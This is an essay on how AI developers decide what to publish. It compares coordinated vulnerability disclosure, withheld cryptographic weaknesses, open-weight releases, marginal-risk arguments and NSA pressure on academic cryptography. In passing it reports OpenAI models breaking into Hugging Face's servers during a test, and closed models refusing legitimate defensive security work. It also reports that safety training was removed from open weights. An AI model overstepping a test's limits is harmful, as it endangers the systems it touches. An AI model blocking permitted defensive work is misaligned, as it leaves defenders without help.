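# Publishing AI methods while withholding security vulnerabilities

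## What AI developers release, and how security flaws are reported

A publication policy sets out which research results an organisation releases, to whom, when and in how much detail. AI developers need such policies for more kinds of results because their models now do original work in mathematics and computer security. In October 2026, OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying large matrices. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government about the weaknesses and kept the details and their methods private.

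Both results are mathematical and came from work with the same kind of model. The matrix result is a general method, meaning an algorithm, training technique or proof that is useful for many purposes and does not point to a particular system to attack. The cryptographic result is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone defeat the security of a particular system or scheme.

### The parts of an AI release

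Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Unbundling AI Openness* that an AI developer makes a separate choice about the openness of each component of a system, and that each component gives the recipient something different. People often call the whole system open or closed, as if the developer made only one choice.

- A paper explains a method and reports how well it worked. Readers with enough skill and computing power can try to rebuild it.
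- An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure. Anyone who understands a published one can program it, and needs nothing further from the developer.
- Training code lets others repeat the training, check the reported results and improve on them, provided they also have suitable data and chips. Code that defines only the model's architecture shows how the model processes its input, but tells little about how it will behave once trained.
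- Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and they largely determine what it can do. Whoever has them can run the model privately, outside the developer's filters and logs, and can train it further. Nobel and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published. A model that anyone can download, run and modify in this way is an open-weight model.
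- Data let a recipient train a competing model, or search the collection for bias, private information and copyrighted text.
- Evaluation results describe a model's capability, meaning what it can do in general, as distinct from any one thing it has produced. They tell a reader that a model can find software flaws without handing over either the model or the flaws.

Nobel and colleagues write that published weights "cannot be taken back". Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model and make more copies without the developer, who cannot alter those copies or switch them off. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can do either overnight.

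The same is true of open-source code, but its maintainers can correct the faulty lines, and most users will want the corrected version. Model weights have no such lines. Developers still routinely change a model's behaviour with a little further training, and could publish the result as a new version, so Nobel and colleagues seem to overstate the difficulty when they conclude that there is no easy way to remove a harmful behaviour short of retraining the whole model. But a person who wants the harmful behaviour has no reason to switch to the new version.

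### Vulnerability, exploit and patch

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) worked with the National Security Agency (NSA) and Japanese, Dutch and British partners to write *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide for software suppliers. The guide defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in software, hardware or configuration. The definition should also include cryptographic schemes, since a scheme can be weak even when every program that runs it is correct.

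An exploit is a working procedure or program that uses a vulnerability. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work. Phones and browsers have several layers of defence, so an attacker often needs a chain of vulnerabilities, one for each layer. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, says it typically discloses only one part of such a chain.

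A patch changes software to remove a vulnerability, and it protects only the people who install it. Willis (2025), writing for Google Project Zero, also describes a delay before users can install it, called the "upstream patch gap". In this gap, the company that makes a chip or its driver has a fix ready, but the manufacturers that build the chip into their products have not yet passed the fix on. During that time the patch can reveal the flaw, because attackers study what changed to work out what was wrong. Project Zero regards a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to public disclosure.

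### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a vulnerability first, and publishing after a fix or a deadline. In the ordinary case it goes like this:

1. The finder privately sends the vendor, or the open-source project, a technical description of the flaw, often with a proof of concept (a small program that triggers it).
2. The vendor confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is, and writes and tests a patch. The finder may check that the patch works.
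3. The vendor releases the patch, and users get some time to install it.
4. The finder and the vendor publish. The flaw receives a CVE identifier, its number in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and defenders can read what was wrong.

When a flaw affects many vendors, or a vendor does not reply, an intermediary can take over coordinating the disclosure. In the United States, CISA does this through its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. If a vendor is unresponsive, CISA may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, even if no patch exists.

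The best-known deadline is the 90 days in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*. A vendor has 90 days from the private report to release a patch, and users then have 30 days to install it before the team publishes details. If the patch comes out on day 47, the team publishes on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes that day. A vendor that commits to a patch within the following 14 days can ask for a grace period, which moves publication to day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw against users, the vendor has 7 days instead of 90.

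For more than a decade, according to Google Project Zero, its researchers let vendors choose when a flaw would be published. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. Meanwhile, other people were finding the same flaws, so an unpublished vulnerability was not necessarily secret. The team then adopted a 90-day deadline, after which it publishes a flaw even if it is unfixed. By July 2025, it had counted 2,131 vulnerabilities under this rule. Vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of them, and the team had published the other 95 before users had a patch.

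Those figures show that vendors can work to a deadline, but they are weaker evidence of whether the 95 early publications hurt anyone. Project Zero judges the short-term effect on attackers to be neutral, because anyone able to turn one of its reports into a reliable attack could have found another way in. It makes an exception for design flaws and logic errors that take little extra work to exploit, which would include some cryptographic weaknesses.

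OpenAI declines to commit to strict disclosure timelines in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). It keeps its reports private by default and usually publishes them only with the vendor's consent. By contrast, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces a 90-day deadline with targets of 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports made on January 1, 2027.

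Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately. Users learn right away that they are exposed and can switch off the affected product, and the vendor has a strong reason to hurry. But attackers learn about the flaw at the same time, and most users can do little until a patch exists. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a long-standing intermediary at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts that users deserve to know about flaws in their products. It still prefers coordination, according to its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, because publishing quickly without a remedy exposes the public to attack.

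At the other extreme, the finder never publishes the flaw. A vendor may fix it without telling anyone, which CISA advises against because customers are far less likely to install an update when they don't know what it is for. An intelligence agency may keep a flaw for its own use. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to use or disclose a flaw. CISA exempts the reports it collects from this process, so researchers need not fear that the government will exploit a flaw they reported for repair. A guide by CISA and its partners warns that even well-meant long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the flaw independently, and that each additional person who knows about it makes a leak more likely.

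### The cryptography behind the later cases

Cryptography protects bank logins, calls, chats and Wi-Fi networks (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break it.

In public-key encryption, each user has two mathematically linked keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. For a digital signature, the holder signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Browsers use signatures to confirm that they have reached the right website, and phones use them to confirm that an update comes from the manufacturer. Neither encryption nor signatures are secure if someone can compute the private key from the public key, so designers choose a mathematical problem that makes this computation too slow to finish. RSA, the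 oldest scheme still in wide use, relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers.

Elliptic-curve schemes use points that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, in arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. Two points can be added by a fixed rule to give a third. The private key is a whole number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, found by adding together d copies of a fixed point G. Repeated doubling makes this quick even when d has 77 digits. Nobody has published a comparably quick way to recover d from Q on a well-chosen curve. The number of steps in the standard textbook attack is roughly the square root of the number of possible keys, so breaking a curve with about 2²⁵⁶ keys takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

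Cryptographers state the work an attack requires as a power of two, so adding one to the exponent doubles the work. Suppose an attacker has a million machines that each perform a trillion steps a second, or about 2⁶⁰ steps a second in total. An attack requiring 2¹²⁸ steps would take about nine trillion years. If a discovery cut this to 2¹²⁰ steps, the attack would be 256 times faster but would still take 37 billion years. If a discovery cut it to 2⁸⁰ steps, the attack would take 12 days. A cryptanalyst may fairly call either discovery a weakness in the scheme, but only the second leads to an exploit.

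Lattice schemes use a different problem. A lattice is a regular grid of points, in cryptography usually in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the shortest step between two grid points, or the grid point nearest to a given location, is hard. A common version starts from the equation b = As + e, again in arithmetic that wraps around. The table of numbers A and the list b are public, s is secret, and e is a list of small random errors. Without e, s would be easy to find by ordinary elimination, but the errors grow with every step of that method and make it fail.

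Post-quantum cryptography exists because a large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve schemes. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes it as algorithms designed to survive a future quantum computer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. Two of them are based on lattice problems: ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which is used for signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they withheld do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

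### Bugs in programs and weaknesses in mathematics

ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve signature scheme, shows how a sound design can fail through bad programming. To sign a message, the program turns it into a number z, picks a fresh random number k, derives a number r from k, and computes

s = (z + rd) / k

where d is the private key and all the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number. The signature is the pair (r, s). Now suppose that a careless programmer lets the program use the same k twice. An eavesdropper who sees both signatures can subtract one equation from the other, which leaves k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂), and can then put k back into the first equation to get d = (s₁k − z₁) / r. The private key is gone, after a few lines of school algebra. Yet the scheme itself is fine. The vendor corrects the program so that it picks a new k each time, the owner replaces the exposed key, and other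 companies' correct programs need no change at all.

If instead someone found a fast way to compute d from Q, every program using the scheme would be exposed, including those that implement it correctly. Correcting the code would not help, because the flaw would be in the scheme itself. The remedy would be a different scheme, which one company could not adopt alone because a browser and a website have to use the same scheme to communicate. Standards bodies would have to agree on the replacement, engineers would have to build it into software libraries, protocols and chips, and users would need new keys. Operators would then have to remove the old scheme, because an attacker might otherwise be able to trick two machines into falling back on it.

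Replacing encryption takes years. US agencies were already replacing older encryption because of the quantum threat, and the CyberScoop reporter Johnson gives 2030 as the date for formally deprecating RSA. In December 2026 the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that its guidance tells them to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them common on websites. The agency warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are and have moved their own migration forward by years, expect to need until the first half of 2027.

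A 90-day deadline makes little sense on that timescale. CISA lists changes to established standards among the reasons it may alter its disclosure timeline. The closest precedent in Project Zero's records is Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in processor design that Google disclosed after 216 days. A new scheme also does not protect messages already recorded under the old one, which can be decrypted once an attack becomes practical. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications.

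A mathematical weakness is also harder to mention safely than a software flaw. Project Zero now announces which product has an unfixed flaw within about a week of each report. Willis argues that this doesn't materially help attackers, because any moderately complex software has flaws. But the internet relies on only a handful of public-key schemes, so naming one as weak would tell rival mathematicians where to look and that there is a weakness to find.

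A developer therefore has good reason to treat a weakness in a deployed scheme with more caution than a general method, but it can't always tell the two apart. In 1982 Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published a procedure for finding short vectors in lattices and used it to factor polynomials, an algebra problem with no apparent bearing on security. Within a few years cryptanalysts were using the procedure to break encryption schemes. Reviewers who considered only the paper's subject would have approved it, and if they had considered every possible use, they would also have withheld a good deal of ordinary mathematics. Seven cases, from the NSA's dealings with academic cryptographers in the 1970s to the weaknesses withheld in December 2026, raise the question of whether there is a workable line between a general method and a vulnerability.

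## Open releases that share models and methods by default

Some AI developers release models and methods by default, which settles most of their publication questions in advance. How much they release varies widely, and they seldom say what they would do if they found a vulnerability during their own research.

### Four releases compared

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, released the most. In November 2025 it published its Olmo 3 models with a technical report, the training data, the code for training and evaluation, and the weights it saved at successive stages of training. An outsider with enough chips can restart training from one of those stages, change the data and see what difference it makes.

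DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with a paper on how it had trained them. It kept the training data and the training code. The central method is short enough to state here. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each answer a reward r, mostly for reaching the correct result. The training software then scores each answer against the rest of its group:

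A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive score, A, more likely and answers with a negative score less likely. If one answer in four is right and earns a reward of 1, its score is about 1.73, and the three wrong answers get −0.58 each. DeepSeek used this method to raise the accuracy of an early version of the model from 15.6% to 71% on problems from a mathematics competition for American school students. Within about a week, Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models, started a public project to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had left out.

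This method works with any reward that a program can compute. If the program gives a reward whenever an exploit succeeds, the same few lines of code train a model to write exploits.

DeepSeek has since opened more of its engineering. On October 20, 2026, it released DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for customers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). In December it added the code that serves its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* that the code has an Apache 2.0 licence, an open-source licence that allows almost any use. DeepSeek also published two hours of figures from its live service that most companies would regard as trade secrets, including revenue of about 118 yuan per chip per hour.

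Mistral, a French company, put the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 on Hugging Face on October 29, 2026. It had opened a preview three weeks earlier but withheld the weights while security companies, selected partners and state authorities tested the model. The licence seems narrower than the previous model's. Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, but it planned its own licence for Large 4, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). The European Open Source AI Index, which records how open each part of a model is, lists no information about the data Mistral used to pretrain Large 3.

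Amazon (2026) released the weights of Ergo, a model for programming and office work, on December 1. Its licence is generous but not open-source (KIberblick, *Amazon Ergo*, 2026). According to KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model*, anyone may run Ergo, change it and build it into a product for free. The main condition is that a company selling hosted access to the model needs a separate agreement if its corporate group takes in more than $20 million a year. Amazon itself sells hosted access to Ergo, so the condition looks like protection against competitors rather than a security measure.

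| | Ai2: Olmo 3 | DeepSeek: R1 and DeepInfer | Mistral: Large 4 | Amazon: Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Full technical report | Paper on the training method | Launch posts with test results | Launch post with test results |
| Code | Training and evaluation code | Code for running models, but not for training R1 | No training code announced at launch | No training code announced at launch |
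| Weights | Yes, including earlier stages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Yes | No | None announced at launch | None announced at launch |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 for the models | MIT (a standard open-source licence) for R1, Apache 2.0 for DeepInfer | Mistral's own | Amazon's own, with a condition for large hosting companies |

All four developers published weights, but three withheld the training data, which outsiders would need in order to check how the models came to behave as they do.

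The developers release more than their stated policies commit them to. Mistral comes closest to a written default, with its stated commitment to building the most capable models and "releasing them openly". DeepSeek says it will add the code for running its future models to DeepInfer. Amazon explains why it opened Ergo but doesn't commit to opening its next model. Ai2 presents the release of the whole training process as the point of Olmo. These statements are about models and code, and none of them makes an exception for vulnerabilities.

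The AI Alliance's *Open Innovation Principles for AI* also contains no exception. The Alliance is an association of companies and universities that IBM and Meta launched in 2023. Its principles encourage developers to choose the highest level of openness that suits their projects, and let each developer decide what that is.

The lack of a stated exception for security flaws doesn't mean that these developers would publish an unpatched one. They may well have an ordinary security policy that they saw no reason to mention in a launch post. But outsiders can't rely on a policy they haven't seen, and a researcher who finds a flaw during an open project has to guess what to do with it.

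### The reasons for the default

Ai2 opens its training data mainly so that others can reproduce and study its results. When Olmo solves a test problem, a researcher can search the data to see whether it already contained the answer. Nobody outside DeepSeek, Mistral or Amazon can check this for those companies' models, so reproducibility is a reason to release far more than most open developers do.

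Open weights allow a good deal of outside scrutiny. The AI Alliance asks developers to let a wide range of people examine their models, datasets and benchmarks where possible. Meta says independent assessments of its published models help it anticipate risks. An outsider with the weights can run as many tests as they like, including tests the developer doesn't want, and the developer can't stop them by closing their account.

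The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *DeepSeek开源推理框架DeepInfer* (2026) that DeepSeek said it opened DeepInfer to reduce other developers' computing costs and energy use, so that more people could afford AI. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, says in *Mistral closes in on Big AI rivals* that he doesn't want a couple of big laboratories to control AI. Open weights help only partly with this. They let many more people use a strong model, but few organisations could afford to train one like Mistral's Large 4, which took 3,800 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

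Developers also have commercial reasons to share. DeepSeek hopes its December release will help other teams run models on Chinese chips, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). The R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* observes that companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft gain influence over industry standards and free improvements from outside programmers. Sharing may also help with recruitment. DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that the company lost very little by publishing. These reasons can change with the market. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that released its tools openly, but later restricted access to its models, partly for competitive reasons.

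Mistral's customers care about uninterrupted access to models. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes how a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, argues that nobody can cut off a company that has its own copy of the weights.

He also argues that defenders need open models, because closed ones may refuse legitimate security work that resembles an attack. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, and then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This is only one incident, and Anthropic could have avoided the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted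 version, though a team may not have time to apply for one during a break-in.

Selective secrecy is also awkward for a project that works in public. Marin, a project to build language models that began at Stanford, proposes its experiments publicly and lets anyone watch the results come in. If its researchers moved one experiment to a private channel, regular followers would notice, and the experiment's topic might be enough to hint at the vulnerability. Fixing a flaw in public can also reveal it.

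Even large open projects keep some information secret for short periods. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, accept reports of security flaws on a private mailing list. Once a fix is ready, their guidelines allow the reporter or an affected party to delay its release by up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Linux is about as public as a software project can be and still makes this exception, so other open projects have reason to set up a private channel before anyone needs it.

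### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for judging open models by their marginal risk. They ask who would misuse the model and how, how much of that harm already happens, and how well existing defences cope with it. Then they look for evidence that the open model makes things worse, consider how hard it would be to defend against the added harm, and list their assumptions. When they applied this method to the automated discovery of software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of the open models of the time to be low, because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the models too.

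In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some future models might be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first. They added that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as by giving researchers controlled access or releasing a model in stages.

President Biden asked the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, whether the government should restrict open weights. Its 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, assessed their marginal risk by comparing them with closed models and with existing technology such as search engines. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions but did not rule them out for later models. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and to be ready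 to act on it.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. Open models have since become much better at security work. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Large 4 scored 79% on a test in which models must find, reproduce and patch real memory errors in open-source programs. The 2024 judgement that open models add little to an attacker's abilities therefore needs new evidence.

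The release of Large 4 itself probably added little. An open model from Xiaomi, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, also scored 79% on that test, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76%. Large 4 scored 51% on a broader index of security skills, behind MiMo at 56% and DeepSeek at 57%, according to Mistral's own chart. Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. The chart doesn't support that claim, but it does support his decision to release the model, because an attacker could already download something at least as good.

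The comparison with closed models is less clear. Mistral says that leading closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored near zero on one of these security tests because they refused to do it. They may be more skilled than any open model, but an attacker first has to get past the refusals. The gap in general ability also depends on the task. In Amazon's figures, published with Ergo, the open Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63% on a test of work in a computer terminal, against 65% for Opus 5.5. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, Kimi scored 13% and Opus 5.5 scored 60%. A serious attack on a well-defended company is a long task, so closed models may still be much more dangerous if an attacker can get them to cooperate.

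A release rule based on marginal risk can miss risk that builds up over many releases. If each new open model scores three points higher than the last on a test of attacking skill, every developer can truthfully say that its own release made little difference, but after ten releases attackers have gained 30 points. The marginal risk argument also doesn't justify a release by the first developer to reach a dangerous level. A developer could address part of the problem by comparing its model with those available a year ago as well as those available today. That wouldn't help much if its competitors kept releasing models regardless, and a US rule on releases would not bind the Chinese companies that make several of the strongest open models.

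### The objections and the replies

Nobody can cut off access to open weights, which is Stock's selling point and also the main objection to them. If someone discovers next year that Large 4 is very good at some kind of attack, Mistral can't withdraw it. Supporters of openness can reply that the damage is limited when similar models are already in circulation, and that a trial period catches some problems. These replies have some force for Large 4 but wouldn't help much with a model that was clearly ahead of the others. Three weeks is also not long to discover what a model can do, especially when users will later train it further and connect it to new tools.

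Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Mistral reports that Large 4, as shipped, refuses 96.6% of malicious security requests in three public test sets. This was the highest rate it measured among open models, compared with 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. During the preview, Mistral gave its testing partners the same model with less moderation, so at least some of the protection depends on settings that Mistral can change. People who have the weights can try to remove the rest through further training, as researchers did with Llama 2-Chat.

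Mistral answers that attackers get around the safeguards of closed models too. This is true, but a company that runs its own model can at least notice the abuse and close the account.

A more promising answer is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. They could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt. I don't expect this approach to carry over well to computer security, because finding a memory error takes much the same knowledge as writing and repairing ordinary code, which is what customers want the model for.

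Fixes to an openly released model do not reach copies that people have already downloaded. Mistral raised Large 4's refusal rate from about 95% to 97% between the preview and the final release. Because it had withheld the weights until then, every published copy included the improvement. If it had published them on October 6, the weaker version would still be in circulation. Supporters of open release can fairly say that users can repair faults themselves without waiting for the developer. This works well for faults that harm the user, such as bad advice or insecure code, but an attacker has no reason to repair a weak safeguard.

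The R Street Institute raises a different security objection, that open AI software gives attackers more to exploit. Its example is Ray, an open-source program for running AI workloads across many machines. In 2024, attackers used a flaw in Ray to steal credentials and take control of servers, and thousands of companies were at risk. I think this is weak evidence against openness. Ray's developers expected users to run it only on private networks, so it accepted commands without checking who had sent them, but some users had exposed it to the internet. A closed program with the same design would have been just as easy to attack. The institute itself notes that flaws in closed systems may last longer because fewer people look for them.

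### Meta's limit on openness

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, makes openness the default but limits it for models that pose catastrophic risks. Meta argues that open AI increases competition and gives people free access to expensive technology. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and sets thresholds based on how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack.

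The framework has three levels. A model at the moderate level would not help significantly with any of the attacks Meta has described, and Meta may release it. A model at the high level would help significantly with an attack, but not enough to make it possible. Meta would not release this model, and would limit access to a small group while it tried to reduce the risk. A model is at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks and Meta can't prevent this, and Meta would stop developing it.

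The list of attacks includes automatically discovering and reliably exploiting critical unknown flaws in popular, well-protected software before defenders can find and patch them. Several AI systems have begun to do something close to this. The threshold concerns a model's capability, so a Meta model could reach it without Meta having found any flaw it needed to report. Meta could also find a serious flaw using a model far below the threshold, and the framework does not cover how to handle that flaw.

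The word "uniquely" makes the rule depend on marginal risk. If another company has already published a model that makes the attack possible, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable it, and the critical threshold no longer clearly applies. Meta also decides each model's risk level itself. The company has become a little less enthusiastic about openness since the framework appeared. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

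### What a vulnerability exception would cover

Making an exception for vulnerabilities would be fairly simple if open projects released only papers and code, but it is harder when they also release a model that can find vulnerabilities.

If a tester used the preview of Large 4 to find an unpatched flaw in a popular video player, Mistral, under an exception for vulnerabilities, would report the flaw privately and withhold the description, the proof of concept and the record of the model's search until there was a fix. It would also have to keep the flaw out of any benchmark or training data it published. Keeping it out matters most for projects like Olmo, which publish their data, but it also matters for open weights, since a model trained on a successful search might reproduce the flaw when someone asks about the same program.

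The exception would not cover the weights, the training method or the model's score on a security test. Once the weights were public, anyone could use the model to search the same video program and might find the same flaw. Keeping the report private would still delay them, because they would have to pick the right program, pay for enough attempts and tell a real flaw from false alarms. The delay would shrink as models became cheaper and more reliable.

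If the tester had reported the flaw on October 6, the first day of the preview, a vendor working to a 90-day deadline would have had until January 4, 2027, to fix it. Mistral published the weights on October 29, 67 days before that deadline. The vendor might have fixed the flaw sooner, but the deadline would not have required it to.

Mistral could have waited for the fix, which makes sense for one serious flaw. But a capable model will keep finding more, and a developer that waits for every fix will never release anything. It is more practical to run the model on the most widely used software before release, report the flaws it finds, and wait a set time for the worst ones to be fixed. This would give maintainers a head start if they had enough people to handle the reports.

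None of this would help with a weakness in a cryptographic scheme that takes years to replace. If an open model could find such a weakness with modest effort, withholding the paper would achieve very little once the weights were released, so the developer would have to decide whether to release the model at all.

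## The NSA and academic cryptography, 1977 to 1999

University cryptographers and the NSA were the first to argue over whether new mathematics was too dangerous to publish. The agency deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's own. It had faced little competition from published research until the 1970s, when academics began to publish their own ciphers. The agency had no clear authority over them.

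### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) received a letter from a member, Joseph Meyer. He warned that publishing papers on encryption, or presenting them at a symposium at Cornell University, might break arms export rules, which covered cryptography. Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to be an NSA employee, as Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*.

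One of the papers described RSA, which three researchers at MIT had just invented. In a toy version, the receiver picks two primes, say 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, and an exponent, say 3. A sender encrypts the number 2 by computing 2³ = 8. The receiver raises 8 to a secret exponent, 27, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 55, which is 2 again. The secret exponent works because 3 × 27 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, and computing 40 requires the two primes. Anyone can factor 55, but real keys use primes so large that factoring their product is impractical. The paper presented a general method for protecting messages and did not identify a system to attack.

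The MIT researchers stopped sending out copies while lawyers considered the letter, according to the ACM (1994), a professional society for computer scientists. The symposium went ahead, and professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind the work if the government prosecuted anyone. The government took no action. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had written on his own initiative, but his view was close to that of his employer, the NSA. According to an internal NSA history, the agency regarded the public-key technique of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman as classified, although the two had invented it without access to classified material.

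The next restriction was an official secrecy order against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. Davida had invented an encryption device, and a foundation linked to the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office ordered him to keep the invention secret, without giving a reason or an end date. If he disclosed it, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

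An applicant could ask the government to lift such an order, most often by showing that the material was already public. In *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, Bremer (1978), the foundation's patent counsel, wrote that the foundation had not used this procedure in what was evidently Davida's case. The university instead got the order lifted through its contacts with the government. Davida protested, his chancellor appealed to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had funded the research, and newspapers covered the story. The government withdrew the order in June 1978.

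Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then admitted that the material had already appeared in the open literature. He blamed middle managers and told the journal *Science* that a senior committee would review future requests. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations rejected this excuse because the law made the head of the agency responsible. The committee also found that the Patent Office had to impose any secrecy order a defence agency requested, and that no court had ever reviewed whether such an order was appropriate.

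Senior review did not prevent a second mistake. A group of Seattle inventors led by Carl Nicolai had applied to patent an inexpensive voice scrambler. It used spread spectrum, which spreads a signal over a wide band of radio frequencies. The NSA's research and communications-security staff both opposed a secrecy order, according to an agency history quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). One official argued that so many similar designs were public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations staff wanted the order, and Inman sided with them because he thought the agency should err on the side of national security when its experts disagreed. Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that the NSA withdrew this order too, on October 11, 1978, after deciding that the danger was less severe than it had thought.

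### Inman's case for limits

Inman made his case publicly in a January 1979 speech. The NSA could read some foreign messages because it had found weaknesses in foreign ciphers. If American academics found the same weaknesses and published them, foreign governments would improve their ciphers. Academic work might also undermine the principles behind the NSA's own encryption devices. According to Wallerstein, the agency also worried that foreign governments would adopt published ciphers it could not break.

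The second argument had some force because the government replaced its encryption equipment slowly. In 1982 it was still using some machines from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030. A published discovery could make a machine unsafe to use long before its replacement was ready.

Inman's other concern applies less well to civilian users. A bank that learns of a weakness in its cipher can replace the cipher and be safer, but an agency that reads a foreign government's messages through the same weakness loses its access when the cipher changes. Inman used "national security" to mean both keeping American messages secret and reading other people's, and a single publication could help one and damage the other. The NSA was therefore a poor judge of whether publication would make the public safer, although it knew more about ciphers than anyone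 else.

Inman wanted limits on a "central core of critical cryptologic information" that was likely to have a discernible effect on national security. He did not ask for a ban on academic cryptography, which he thought would be a disservice to everyone. He thought the rules should be as clear as secrecy allowed, the government should have to prove its case in court, and anyone who lost money should be compensated promptly. These conditions were stricter than those the law then placed on secrecy orders.

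He could not show outsiders why even these limits were necessary. He told Congress in 1980 that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which the country had lost vital information because of publication, but that he could not describe them in public. He also said that nothing academics had published so far was new to the government. The agency was more afraid of how far the same people might advance in ten years.

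### Voluntary review before publication

The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 in response to Inman's call for a dialogue. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. They did not seek security clearances, so they could not examine the agency's evidence. They agreed to assume that publication could sometimes harm national security, and voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of restraint before publication.

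The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not assess the need for secrecy, and proposed a voluntary system in 1981:

1. The NSA would consult the professional societies about which areas of research to cover, and invite authors in those areas to submit their manuscripts.
2. An author who agreed would send a paper to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA would reply promptly. It could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. It could also ask the author not to publish at all, according to Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*.
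4. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
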